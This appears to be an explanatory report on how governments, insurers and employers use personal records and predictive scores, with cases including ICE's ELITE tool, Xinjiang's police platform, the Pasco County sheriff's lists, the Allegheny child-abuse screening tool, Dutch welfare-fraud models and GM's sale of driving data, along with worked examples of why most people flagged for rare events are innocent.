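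In its official inventory of AI systems, DHS says that ELITE produces "normalized address data" and is not supposed to be a principal basis for decisions with legal effects. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids* that this description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category, for which federal policy requires extra risk controls. ELITE does produce address data, but when officers choose a street because the map shows many targets there, they are basing much of their decision on that data.

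It is less certain whether ELITE uses Medicaid records. The guide lists HHS as a source of addresses, along with the US immigration service and CLEAR, probably a commercial database sold by Thomson Reuters. The EFF, a digital rights group, took "HHS" to include Medicaid, and several news reports have stated the link as fact. The inference is reasonable because ICE had signed an agreement to get Medicaid addresses. But HHS also has other address files, including those on adults who take in migrant children who arrived alone. At the time of the Woodburn arrests, a court had also barred ICE from using Medicaid data from some states, including Oregon. If ICE obeyed the court, the addresses used in those arrests came from another source.

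No one has shown that the file of 7 January went into ELITE, either. The government denied in February and March that the file had entered any enforcement database. ICE did send it to Palantir, the company behind the tool, but that doesn't prove the denial false. Palantir says that it only processes data for its customers and plays no active part in what they collect or do with it. The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued for ICE's records on the tool (404 Media, *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*), which may settle some of these questions.

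### Xinjiang's platform and the free health checks

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, have used data both to locate people and to decide who is suspicious. From 2017 the authorities there detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. The Chinese government said it was running vocational training centres to prevent extremism.

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018, citing official Chinese sources, that the platform also draws on health, family planning, banking and legal records. In 2019 the organisation published an analysis of a mobile app connected to the platform, which a security company had helped it reverse engineer. Officials used the app to record details as specific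 as a person's height in centimetres. The app also instructed them to investigate people who had used unusually large amounts of electricity, had stopped using their phones or had installed any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

These signals appear to rely on simple rules, such as checking whether a car's driver is also its registered owner. Human Rights Watch found no sign in the app of a model trained on past cases to predict who would commit violence. The platform does make a kind of forecast, since it marks people as possible threats before they have done anything illegal, but the police seem to have decided themselves what it should treat as suspicious and written those rules by hand.

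The best evidence of what followed is a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed about 24,400 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious". Officials sent more than 15,600 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. However, a separate list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch analysed in 2020, also attributes detentions to the platform. The reasons listed were often lawful behaviour, such as studying the Quran or having relatives abroad.

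The health checks were a separate programme. In 2017 Human Rights Watch published official guidelines for collecting DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents of Xinjiang aged 12 to 65. Police and local officials were to take the fingerprints and scans. Medical staff were to collect the DNA and blood types during a free annual check-up called Physicals for All, and pass them to the police. State media reported that nearly 19 million people had a check-up that year. The government presented the programme as a health service, and many patients may well have benefited from it. It is unclear whether anyone told them that their DNA and blood types would go to the police.

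The guidelines show that the authorities planned to use medical appointments to build a police database, and the attendance figure shows that the appointments took place, but neither shows how many samples the police received. The inference that DNA or blood types from the check-ups helped the platform choose people for detention is fairly weak, because the signals researchers found in the app concern behaviour and relationships. DNA is more useful for confirming someone's identity or tracing a relative than for deciding whom to suspect.

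### The Rohingya list

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government later registered the refugees and gave them identity cards, which they needed for food and other aid. Bangladesh then gave Myanmar details of at least 830,000 of them, including photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let return.

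Human Rights Watch, which revealed this in 2021, interviewed 24 refugees. Nearly all of them said no one had told them at registration that their data might go to Myanmar. Their printed receipts had a box recording their agreement, but were in English, which few of them could read. Some went into hiding in the camps when they learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, because they feared being forced to go.

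UNHCR denied breaking its own rules. It said staff had explained what the registration was for and had separately asked each family whether Bangladesh could share its data with Myanmar. It said families who refused still received their cards and the same help. The agency could also have argued that, without the transfer, refugees who wanted to go home would have had trouble proving they came from Myanmar, which has long denied most Rohingya citizenship.

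Twenty-four interviews cannot show how often staff failed to explain the question. But even a properly worded question is a poor test of consent when the person asking it also hands out the card a family needs to get food. To consent freely, the families had to believe that refusing was safe, and many had little reason to trust any official collecting information. The list was dangerous because of who received it, and no model was involved.

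### What a model adds to a list

The Dutch and Rohingya cases show that a government can do great harm with just a list. A model changes the work of finding people in four ways, and the simplest is ranking. Lists go out of date, so officers can waste time at old addresses. If a model scores each address by its source and age, a team with a daily arrest target can start with the arrests most likely to succeed. People who keep their doctor informed of their address would tend to rank higher than people who move often or have little contact with the state.

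A computer also lets a few officials search far more records. Before the Second World War, checking one file against another meant pulling cards out of drawers. Xinjiang's platform produced an average of nearly 3,500 names a day in the week described in the leaked bulletin. Officials could not have considered each person very carefully, and an official who let someone go would have had to answer for it if that person later did something violent.

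The biggest change is that suspicion can fall on people who were on no list. For example, nobody had recorded the Uyghurs with high electricity bills as extremists. Forecasts of rare behaviour are also wrong about most of the people they flag. Suppose 1,000 people in a region of 10 million are planning violence, and a remarkably good model flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 of the planners and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning violence.

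A model can also estimate information that the state chose not to collect. French censuses had not asked about religion since 1872, so the police in occupied Paris had to order Jews to register. A government today could try to estimate religion or ancestry from names, addresses and purchases, much as Kenny and colleagues estimated the ethnicity of voters in North Carolina. Many of the estimates would be wrong, and people misidentified by their surnames would suffer. Leaving a question off the census form is still worthwhile, but it no longer prevents a government from estimating the answer.

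## School, health and welfare records used to predict crime, abuse and fraud

Police, child-protection agencies and welfare offices use records to estimate who may commit a crime, harm a child or claim money they are not owed. Many of these records come from schools, clinics and benefit offices, which collected them to help people. A correct warning could save a child's life, but a false one can send deputies or investigators to the home of a family that has done nothing wrong.

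### Pasco County's two lists

In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had for years kept a secret list of schoolchildren who it thought could "fall into a life of crime". Analysts started with the more than 30,000 pupils at schools where the office had stationed deputies, and combined three sets of records. The school district provided grades, attendance and discipline records, which it collected to spot pupils at risk of failing. Florida's child-welfare agency provided histories of abuse and neglect, through a database that police use to investigate abuse and find missing children. The office's own files covered arrests, running away, custody disputes and friendships.

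The analysts used fixed thresholds, not a model trained on past cases, to give each child one of four labels, from "on track" to "critical", in each of 16 categories. One D on a report card or three absences in a quarter was enough for "at risk". A child who had been the victim of a personal crime was "off track". The analysts merged everything about abuse and family trouble into one overall label because they were not allowed to disclose most of the details. A deputy could still tell from that label that something had gone wrong in a child's home.

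The office did not tell the 420 children on the list or their parents, and the schools superintendent said he had not known about this use of the data. The office said the list also covered children at risk of self-harm or of becoming victims, and that deputies used it only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes. Some children may well have benefited, but the office's manual described the list only as a way to find future offenders. It also encouraged school deputies to use their relationships with pupils to look for "the seeds of criminal activity".

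The office does not seem to have tested how many of the listed children went on to offend. It relied on a 2015 study that linked childhood trauma to serious offending. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, told the newspaper that such links are "extremely weak" and that the vast majority of children picked out this way would never get into serious trouble. Even a real link can be almost useless for prediction. If trauma doubled the risk of becoming a serious offender from 1% to 2%, 98 out of 100 traumatised children would still not become one.

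In May 2021 the school district and the sheriff agreed to end school deputies' access to pupil data, though an analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access (Associated Press, 2021). The US Department of Education was then investigating whether the sharing had broken federal law. Sheriff Chris Nocco said the office had never used grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal. Officials also said they listed only pupils who had committed a crime, according to Florida Politics. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the manual's instruction that analysts drop only the children who were "on track" in every category.

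The office had a second list, of "prolific offenders", which included adults and teenagers. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* describes how software gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. People scored higher if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then picked about 100 people by hand. Over five years, deputies made more than 12,500 visits to check on people the office had targeted. In about four months, they went at least 21 times to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old who had been arrested once. They also looked for reasons to fine families, and fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens.

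The office credited its approach with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*. But the newspaper found a similar fall in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the visits worked.

A young woman on the second list and three parents of people on it sued in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in its *Order* (2024) that the written policies were not unconstitutional in themselves, but that a trial would have to settle how deputies had applied them. The sheriff settled that December, just before the trial, paying $105,000 and promising not to bring the programme back. In the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), both sides state that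 deputies' visits went beyond what the law allows any visitor to do at a front door and interfered with family life, but the sheriff denies liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore somewhat overstated the result when they announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution (Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*). The agreement does not mention the school list, so the case left open whether police may score pupils in this way.

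### Predicting homicide in Britain

The UK's Ministry of Justice began a Homicide Prediction Project in January 2023 to find out whether newer methods and local police data could predict homicide better. The ministry already had a formula that estimated whether an offender would commit a seriously harmful offence within two years. The project became widely known in 2025, when the campaign group Statewatch published documents about it.

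According to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), the people studied had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full risk assessment. Their data came from probation, prisons, the national police computer and Greater Manchester Police. The police force's data included "health markers" for mental health, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability, which officials expected to have "significant predictive power". Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reports that the fields also included a person's age when they first appeared as a victim and when they first had contact with the police. Police often learn these details because someone has asked them for help. For example, an officer who finds a man about to take his own life might record it so that colleagues treat him carefully next time. That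 record could later raise his estimated risk of killing someone else.

Statewatch and the ministry disagree about whose data the ministry used. Statewatch says the force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry says it obtained police data only on the convicted people in its study. Many convicted people have also been victims or have harmed themselves, so some of the sensitive entries are consistent with both accounts. But if the force also shared data on people with no convictions, the ministry's account is wrong.

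The ministry described the project as research that would not affect anyone's path through the justice system, but in its data protection assessment it promised a final report that would consider future operational use (Euronews, 2025). The work was due to end in December 2024. In October 2024, officials refused to answer new questions because the project's status had changed too little, and said they had carried out no internal review (Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2024). The ministry later renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". It does not appear to have published any accuracy figures or a decision on whether to use the results.

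Predictions of reoffending already influence sentencing, prison categories and probation in England and Wales. The current system, OASys, scores more than 1,300 people a day, and the government planned to replace it in 2026, according to Statewatch. An official study published in 2015 found its predictions less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. The homicide research could help shape the replacement, but the published documents don't establish that it will.

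### Why most people flagged for a rare event are innocent

Homicide is rare even among people with convictions, and this limits what any model can do. Suppose that 100 people out of 100,000 will commit a certain crime. A model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 future offenders and 4,995 other people, so only 1.6% of the 5,075 people flagged are true cases. The same model does much better when the crime is common:

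| Future offenders among 100,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

The model flags 80% of future offenders and 5% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a future offender by 16. Odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 4, or 80%, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 16 to 999, or about 1.6%. For half of the people flagged in the top row to be future offenders, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 of the people who would not offend.

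In the top row, 99.98% of the people without a flag will not commit the crime. This is less impressive than it may look, because declaring all 100,000 people harmless without checking any records would be right for about 99.9% of them.

Tools for predicting violence work better among people who have often been violent already. Engineering Evil's *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (2012) reproduces a summary of a review in the medical journal *BMJ* that covered 73 samples and 24,827 people. Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% later committed a violent offence, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. The reviewers concluded that such tools should not be the only basis for detaining or releasing anyone.

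As with Marta's score, the harm from a wrong flag depends on how officials use it. If deputies visited each of the 5,075 people in the top row 21 times, they would make more than 100,000 visits to people who were never going to commit the crime.

### A score for reports of child abuse

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that estimates how likely a child is to be placed in foster care later. It uses hundreds of data elements, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). The records cover earlier child-protection cases, jail, mental health treatment and public benefits. Models with far fewer data elements often do nearly as well. The county introduced a second version of the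 tool in December 2018.

Screeners see the score along with the allegation and use their own judgement. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, but screeners can decide otherwise, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022).

Family records can help a county assess a report of possible child abuse. A caller who heard a child crying through a wall may know nothing about the family, while the county may have a record that the child's brother was badly hurt two years ago. Someone who ignored that record could miss a child in danger. An investigation can also lead to help, although many parents experience it as a threat to take their children away.

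### Fuller files on people who use public services

A county knows much more about families who depend on it than about families who pay for private care. Suppose 1,000 families use public services and 1,000 pay privately, and 100 families in each group include a parent in treatment for addiction. If serious neglect will occur in 20% of those families and 2% of the others, each group will have 38 cases.

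The county has treatment records only for the first group. Its model correctly gives the 100 families with treatment records a score of 20%. It can't tell the other 1,900 families apart, so it gives them all a score of about 3%, because 56 of them will have a case of serious neglect. If the county investigates every family above 10%, it will visit 100 families who use public services and none who pay privately. It will find 20 of the 38 cases in the first group and none in the second.

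The model underestimates the risk in families with the same problem and a private doctor, though it does not overestimate the risk in the families it flags. As a result, only the poorer families have to explain themselves to an investigator. The county could remove treatment records from the model, but the model would then miss those 20 cases. A parent who saw a neighbour investigated might avoid treatment.

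The political scientist Virginia Eubanks raised this objection to the Allegheny tool in 2018. The county replied that her article contained "numerous inaccuracies" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Using a service does not necessarily raise a family's score, because training could give a negative weight to a record such as regular check-ups. But changing the weights cannot add treatment records that the county never had.

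Pasco's lists had a similar fault. Someone who repeatedly called the police about a violent partner could end up with the five reports that raised a person's score, while someone who fled to a relative's house without calling anyone would have none.

### When officials decide the outcome

These models also learn from proxies, which are outcomes that stand in for the ones officials want to prevent. Police records use arrests as a proxy for crime, and the Allegheny child-protection model used foster care placements as a proxy for serious harm. The people who use the scores often help produce the proxy outcomes.

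Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each commit an offence. Police patrol the first district more heavily, so they arrest 40 offenders there and 20 in the second. A model trained on arrests gives people in the first district a score of 4% and people in the second 2%, although they are equally likely to offend. If the police keep the same patrols and check the model against next year's arrests, it will seem accurate. If they respond to the scores by moving officers from the second district to the first, they might arrest 50 people in the first and 10 in the second. The ratio of arrests would rise from 2:1 to 5:1 without any change in how people behaved.

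The Pasco programme could produce the same effect with a single teenager. Deputies who visited a teenager repeatedly had more chances to notice an offence, and an arrest gave the teenager more points.

Foster care placement is a better proxy than arrest in some ways, because it is a serious step that a court normally reviews. But if caseworkers and judges remove children from poor families more readily than from rich ones for the same neglect, a model trained on their decisions will learn the same bias. Researchers can partly check for this with an outcome the agency does not control. In 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues found in hospital records that children with high Allegheny scores were treated for injuries more often than those with low scores. This is fairly good evidence that the scores reflect real danger and not just the county's habits. It is less informative about neglect, which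 often causes no injury that a hospital would treat.

### Dutch attempts to score welfare fraud

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from many public agencies and compared them with a risk model to produce reports on people who might deserve investigation. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* explains that officials used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which created a risk of stigmatising people for their income or ethnicity. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so outsiders could not check how well they worked.

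On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Secrecy was central to the decision, because without seeing the model or having some other safeguard in its place, the judges could not be satisfied that the intrusion was always proportionate. They also found too few guarantees of purpose limitation and data minimisation, according to Rechtenadvies (2020), a legal blog. They struck down this law but left room for fraud detection with better safeguards, and Dutch cities went on using their own models.

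Rotterdam had a model that ranked people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that it used personal characteristics such as age, sex and marital status, along with details of behaviour. The city agreed to show journalists how the model worked and accidentally gave them the training data too. This let them examine the model much more closely than the people it scored could. The mistake was useful to the public, but it also disclosed data about welfare recipients and could have done serious harm if the files had gone to someone less careful. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021.

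Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications needed investigation. It used municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The city consulted outside experts and chose a type of model that lets people see how much each feature adds to a score. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says Smart Check used only 15 criteria, none considered sensitive.

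An early version still wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others, to spread the errors more evenly. The later version was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. Leaving nationality and sex out of a model does not prevent such bias, because family composition and earlier claims can differ between the groups. Balancing the errors on old applications also doesn't guarantee balance on new ones.

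Smart Check also used a proxy for ineligibility. According to Lighthouse Reports, its developers designed it to reproduce the first screening by city staff, who forwarded doubtful applications to an investigator. A model could do this almost perfectly and still be poor at finding people who were not entitled to benefits, because it would copy the staff's mistakes. An investigator still had to look at each flagged application, so a flag did not automatically lead to refusal.

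The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists Smart Check as out of use since September 2023. Paul de Koning, who worked on it for the city, had seen it as a step towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to applicants' rights, according to an *MIT Technology Review* investigation republished by 1619 Education. One failed pilot can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a city can carefully try to build a fair model and still not succeed.

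### Whether people would judge better without a score

Defenders of these models point out that officials would read the same records anyway. A call screener with a few minutes to decide may notice an old arrest and overlook a recent injury, and a colleague may do the opposite. A model at least gives identical files identical scores. Researchers can measure bias in its scores and developers can try to correct it, which is harder with dozens of employees.

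There is little direct evidence that scores make people more consistent. Allegheny County's first evaluation of its screening tool looked at 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the tool was introduced, and found no sign that their decisions had become more consistent (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). With so few screeners, the evaluation could have missed a modest improvement. The screeners also may not have followed the scores closely. A separate study found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time (Medical Xpress, 2022).

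The evidence on racial disparities is more favourable. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared changes after the tool's introduction with changes in cases it should not have affected. It found that the tool reduced disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child from home. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool, so caution is warranted, but a second evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, also found smaller disparities, with "suggestive evidence" that the gap in removals had disappeared. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that these results closely match those of a randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado. A randomised trial is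 stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because chance decides which reports get a score.

Critics of the Allegheny tool estimated that if it had made the decisions alone, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others (Medical Xpress (2022)). This estimate and the evaluators' apparently opposite finding can both be true, because the critics compared the tool alone with screeners who could overrule it, while the evaluators compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not. On this evidence, people and scores together produced smaller disparities than either did alone, which supports using a score as advice rather than basing decisions on it alone.

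In the first evaluation, the gap in opened cases shrank because the county opened more cases for white children, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that Black families fared better. Logan Stapleton of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the critics, told the Associated Press that the tool was not reducing the impact on Black families. The change was an improvement if the additional white children needed help that they would otherwise have missed. If they didn't, the county narrowed the gap only by investigating more white families unnecessarily.

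Abandoning a formula can also make decisions harder to examine. In January 2023 the Pasco sheriff's office replaced "prolific offenders" with "focused offenders", whom staff choose without objective scoring. The old points system was crude, but its written rules let journalists and lawyers see that a crime victim could receive a higher score. In Allegheny, outside researchers have been able to test the model, but families are not allowed to see their own scores. A mother under investigation cannot find out whether the caller's allegation or her own treatment for depression years earlier prompted it.

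## Insurance, jobs and people who stop using services

Insurers and employers can use a score to exclude people without accusing them of anything. An insurer can raise a premium or cancel a policy, and an employer can hire someone else. Other people avoid services because they fear who might see the records, and some of them lose medical care as a result.

### From driving badges to insurance reports

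General Motors (GM) has offered OnStar, a connected service that can call for help after a crash, since 1996. It later added Smart Driver, which it presented as a way for customers to assess their own driving. Drivers could earn badges and keep up "streaks". The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that GM was also selling their records to Verisk, under a contract from December 2016, and to LexisNexis, under one from August 2019. Both companies compile reports on American consumers. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.)

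Software in the car recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and seat belt use, with the time and place. Verisk and LexisNexis used the vehicle's identification number to match these events to a named customer and compiled reports that typically covered six months. Parker Poe's *FTC Finalizes Order Alleging Improper Collection and Sale* (2026) says some recipients also turned the data into risk scores for insurers. Many drivers discovered the reports only when an insurer refused them cover, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. These reports reached businesses that acted on them, unlike most of the false terrorist markings in the TransUnion case, which never left the company's files.

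Most customers signed up at the dealership. A single button accepted both Smart Driver and unrelated alerts, such as tyre pressure warnings, and the summary on the next screen listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. A group of states that sued GM says dealers paid staff bonuses for enrolling customers. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that the states also say GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers they were not enrolled, then quietly removed them without withdrawing the data it had already sold.

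GM stopped sending data to the two companies in March 2024, after *The New York Times* reported on the practice. The FTC announced its allegations and a proposed order on 16 January 2025 (Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*) and issued the final order in January 2026. GM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, even if a customer agrees. For 20 years it must get separate consent for each unrelated service that uses such data, with exceptions such as emergencies. One clause combines data minimisation and purpose limitation by allowing GM to collect only what a specific purpose reasonably requires and generally to use the data only for that purpose. GM must also delete most of its old data and ask the companies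 that received it to do the same. The order binds only GM, so those companies can refuse, but GM may not send more data to any company that hasn't confirmed receiving the request.

The FTC could not win money for drivers because the Supreme Court had limited its power to do so in 2021. In October 2026, however, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle claims by 35 states and the District of Columbia that it sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*). The money, about $21 per driver, goes to the states. California had settled separately for $12.75 million in May, in its attorney general's first action to enforce the state's data minimisation rules (Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe*, 2026).

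The scale of the financial harm is unclear. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* says insurers used the data to help set rates for "some consumers". Nobody can say whether GM's customers lost money overall without knowing how many drivers paid more and how many less.

### Whether accurate prices are fair

Insurers say that monitoring rewards good driving through lower premiums, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). Behind this is the idea of actuarial fairness, which means that each customer pays the expected cost of their own claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and every crash costs $10,000. Of these customers, 800 are careful and have a 5% chance of a crash each year, and 200 are risky and have a 15% chance. The insurer expects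 70 crashes, or $700,000 in claims. Ignoring its expenses and profit, it could share the cost in several ways:

| How the insurer sets premiums | Careful drivers | Risky drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same | 800 pay $700 | 200 pay $700 |
| It knows each driver's true risk | 800 pay $500 | 200 pay $1,500 |
| It uses a score that flags 70% of risky drivers and 10% of careful ones | 720 pay $577, 80 pay $1,136 | 60 pay $577, 140 pay $1,136 |
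| 600 careful drivers volunteer to prove they are careful | 600 pay $500, 200 pay $1,000 | 200 pay $1,000 |

The insurers' argument is strongest in the second row. Under a single price, careful drivers pay $200 a year towards other people's crashes. Speeding is mostly a choice, and it endangers people who have no say in it. A record of actual driving could also save a careful 19-year-old a lot of money compared with the high price for that age.

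Real scores belong in the third row. The 80 careful drivers whom the score wrongly flags pay more than twice what their own driving costs the insurer. The insurer has little reason to find them, because its prices are right on average for both flagged and unflagged customers. GM's data could easily lead to such mistakes. A driver may brake hard because a child has run into the road, and a nurse on night shifts has to drive late. The reports were also tied to the car, so a customer's record could include their son's driving. Drivers who have sued GM allege that the data was "inaccurate, flawed, and materially misleading", according to court papers published by the law firm CPM Legal.

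Secrecy weakened the insurers' case further. Drivers who know about a score can slow down to improve it, which may prevent crashes, but those who thought they were collecting badges did not have that reason to slow down.

Actuarial fairness is also less attractive when people cannot change the risk. A health insurer that priced risk accurately would charge Marta more for having diabetes. If a forecast showed that someone was certain to need a $30,000 operation next year, their actuarially fair premium would be $30,000, so insurance would be useless to them. A society can reasonably want speeding drivers to pay for their own risk while wanting to share the cost of illness.

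Two trade associations, for insurers and for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. Both argued that it would harm consumers, and the insurers' association added that it would limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026) replies that GM's customers can still get a discount by sending driving data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. This is a good answer for drivers who want a discount. The data companies also argued that the ban would deprive consumers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They have a point, because that law requires insurers to tell customers when they turn them down or charge them more because of a consumer report, and many drivers learned from these notices that their data had been shared.

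Voluntary sharing also harms drivers who don't share, as the last row of the table shows. Once most careful drivers have volunteered their data, the insurer raises the price for everyone else. The 200 careful drivers who only wanted privacy now pay $300 more than under the single price. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described this in 2011 as the "unraveling" of privacy, in which each person who discloses makes silence more expensive for the rest.

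### Screening job applicants by voice

An employer has even less reason than an insurer to explain a refusal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagined an employer using a depression detector trained on psychiatric patients, and the case has some basis in fact. In heise online's *AI models*, an interview with both researchers, Mühlhoff says that human resources departments already want such systems. The article also mentions a company that offers to recognise depressed applicants by their voice, but it does not name the company or any employer that has used the software. Nothing in the article suggests that the software was trained on patients' recordings, so this use of patient data to screen applicants remains hypothetical.

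Employers have used software to judge recorded interviews. The American company HireVue used to score applicants partly on their facial expressions. It announced in 2021 that it had stopped, although it still analysed what applicants said. HireVue sold these scores as a measure of suitability for a job, not of mental health, but a model could penalise depression without anyone intending it. For example, if a company trained a model on recordings of its most successful salespeople, the model might learn to mark down slow, flat speech, which is common in people with depression.

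Suppose a voice model wrongly flags a quarter of applicants without depression as having it. An employer who rejected everyone it flagged would wrong those applicants and also the ones who do have depression, since many people with depression do their jobs well. The harm grows if many employers buy the same model. If five employers used different models with this error rate, and the models' errors were unrelated, an applicant without depression would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged by all five. If all five used one model that always gave the same result for the same voice, the chance would be one in four.

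The law may already forbid some of this. In the United States, employers generally may not give medical examinations before making a job offer, and a test designed to detect depression would probably count as one. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, but a seller might argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion. Neither rule would help much if the model only produced a score for "energy". Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose restricting the medical model to its original purpose, an idea discussed in a later section.

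### Immigrants who avoid medical care

Some people protect themselves by avoiding services that would record their data. After the US government began passing Medicaid patients' addresses to immigration authorities in 2025, immigrants without legal status had a reason not to register at a hospital. An autumn 2025 survey of immigrants by KFF and *The New York Times* found that some had avoided medical care or public programmes because of immigration fears, most commonly those likely to lack legal status.

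The survey is good evidence that people were afraid, but weak evidence that data sharing was the cause. Immigration raids were in the news at the same time, and in January 2025 the government had lifted its restrictions on arrests at hospitals, so patients who stayed at home may have feared being arrested at the hospital rather than having their data shared.

A fall in health programme enrolment in Illinois or California could reflect either fear or the loss of eligibility. Both states' data had gone to immigration authorities, but Illinois also ended a state-funded programme for immigrants aged 42 to 64 in July 2025, and California stopped admitting new undocumented adults to its own programme in January 2026.

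*Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), an older study by the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, gives more convincing evidence about cause. It examined Secure Communities, a programme that ran fingerprints from every local police arrest through immigration databases. The government introduced the programme county by county from 2008, so the researchers could compare counties that had it with those that did not yet. They found that it made Hispanic citizens less likely to sign up for food stamps and health insurance, especially if they lived with noncitizens. It had little effect in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities.

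The government could not deport these citizens, so they were probably afraid for relatives. The study concerns police records, and the effect may be larger or smaller for Medicaid. Still, the findings make it likely that sharing Medicaid addresses would keep away some people who are entitled to care, such as the citizen children of undocumented parents.

### NHS opt-outs and Palantir

A patient in England who opts out of data sharing still gets treated, so opting out is a much milder form of withdrawal. The health innovation minister, James Frith, gave the figure of about 60,000 additional opt-outs in a letter to MPs dated 21 August 2026. Stanciuc reports that Frith was worried about mistrust of Palantir, which leads the suppliers of the NHS Federated Data Platform. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the platform connects records that NHS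 organisations hold in different systems, for example to schedule operations. Frith attributed the rise in opt-outs to increased media interest.

The increase is about 0.1% of England's population. It is much smaller than the increase after a 2021 plan to collect GP records, which pushed the opt-out rate above 5%, but three times the rise of about 20,000 when the government announced the platform in 2023.

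The timing gives some support to Frith's explanation. Opt-outs were broadly stable through 2025 and then jumped in May and June 2026, around the time of reports that Palantir would have "unlimited access" to patient data, according to Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026). But that spring there was also a public argument about digital identity cards, and the records of half a million UK Biobank participants appeared for sale in April. By July, campaigners were running "Not with my NHS data" (National Data Guardian, 2026). The effects of these events cannot be separated using national totals.

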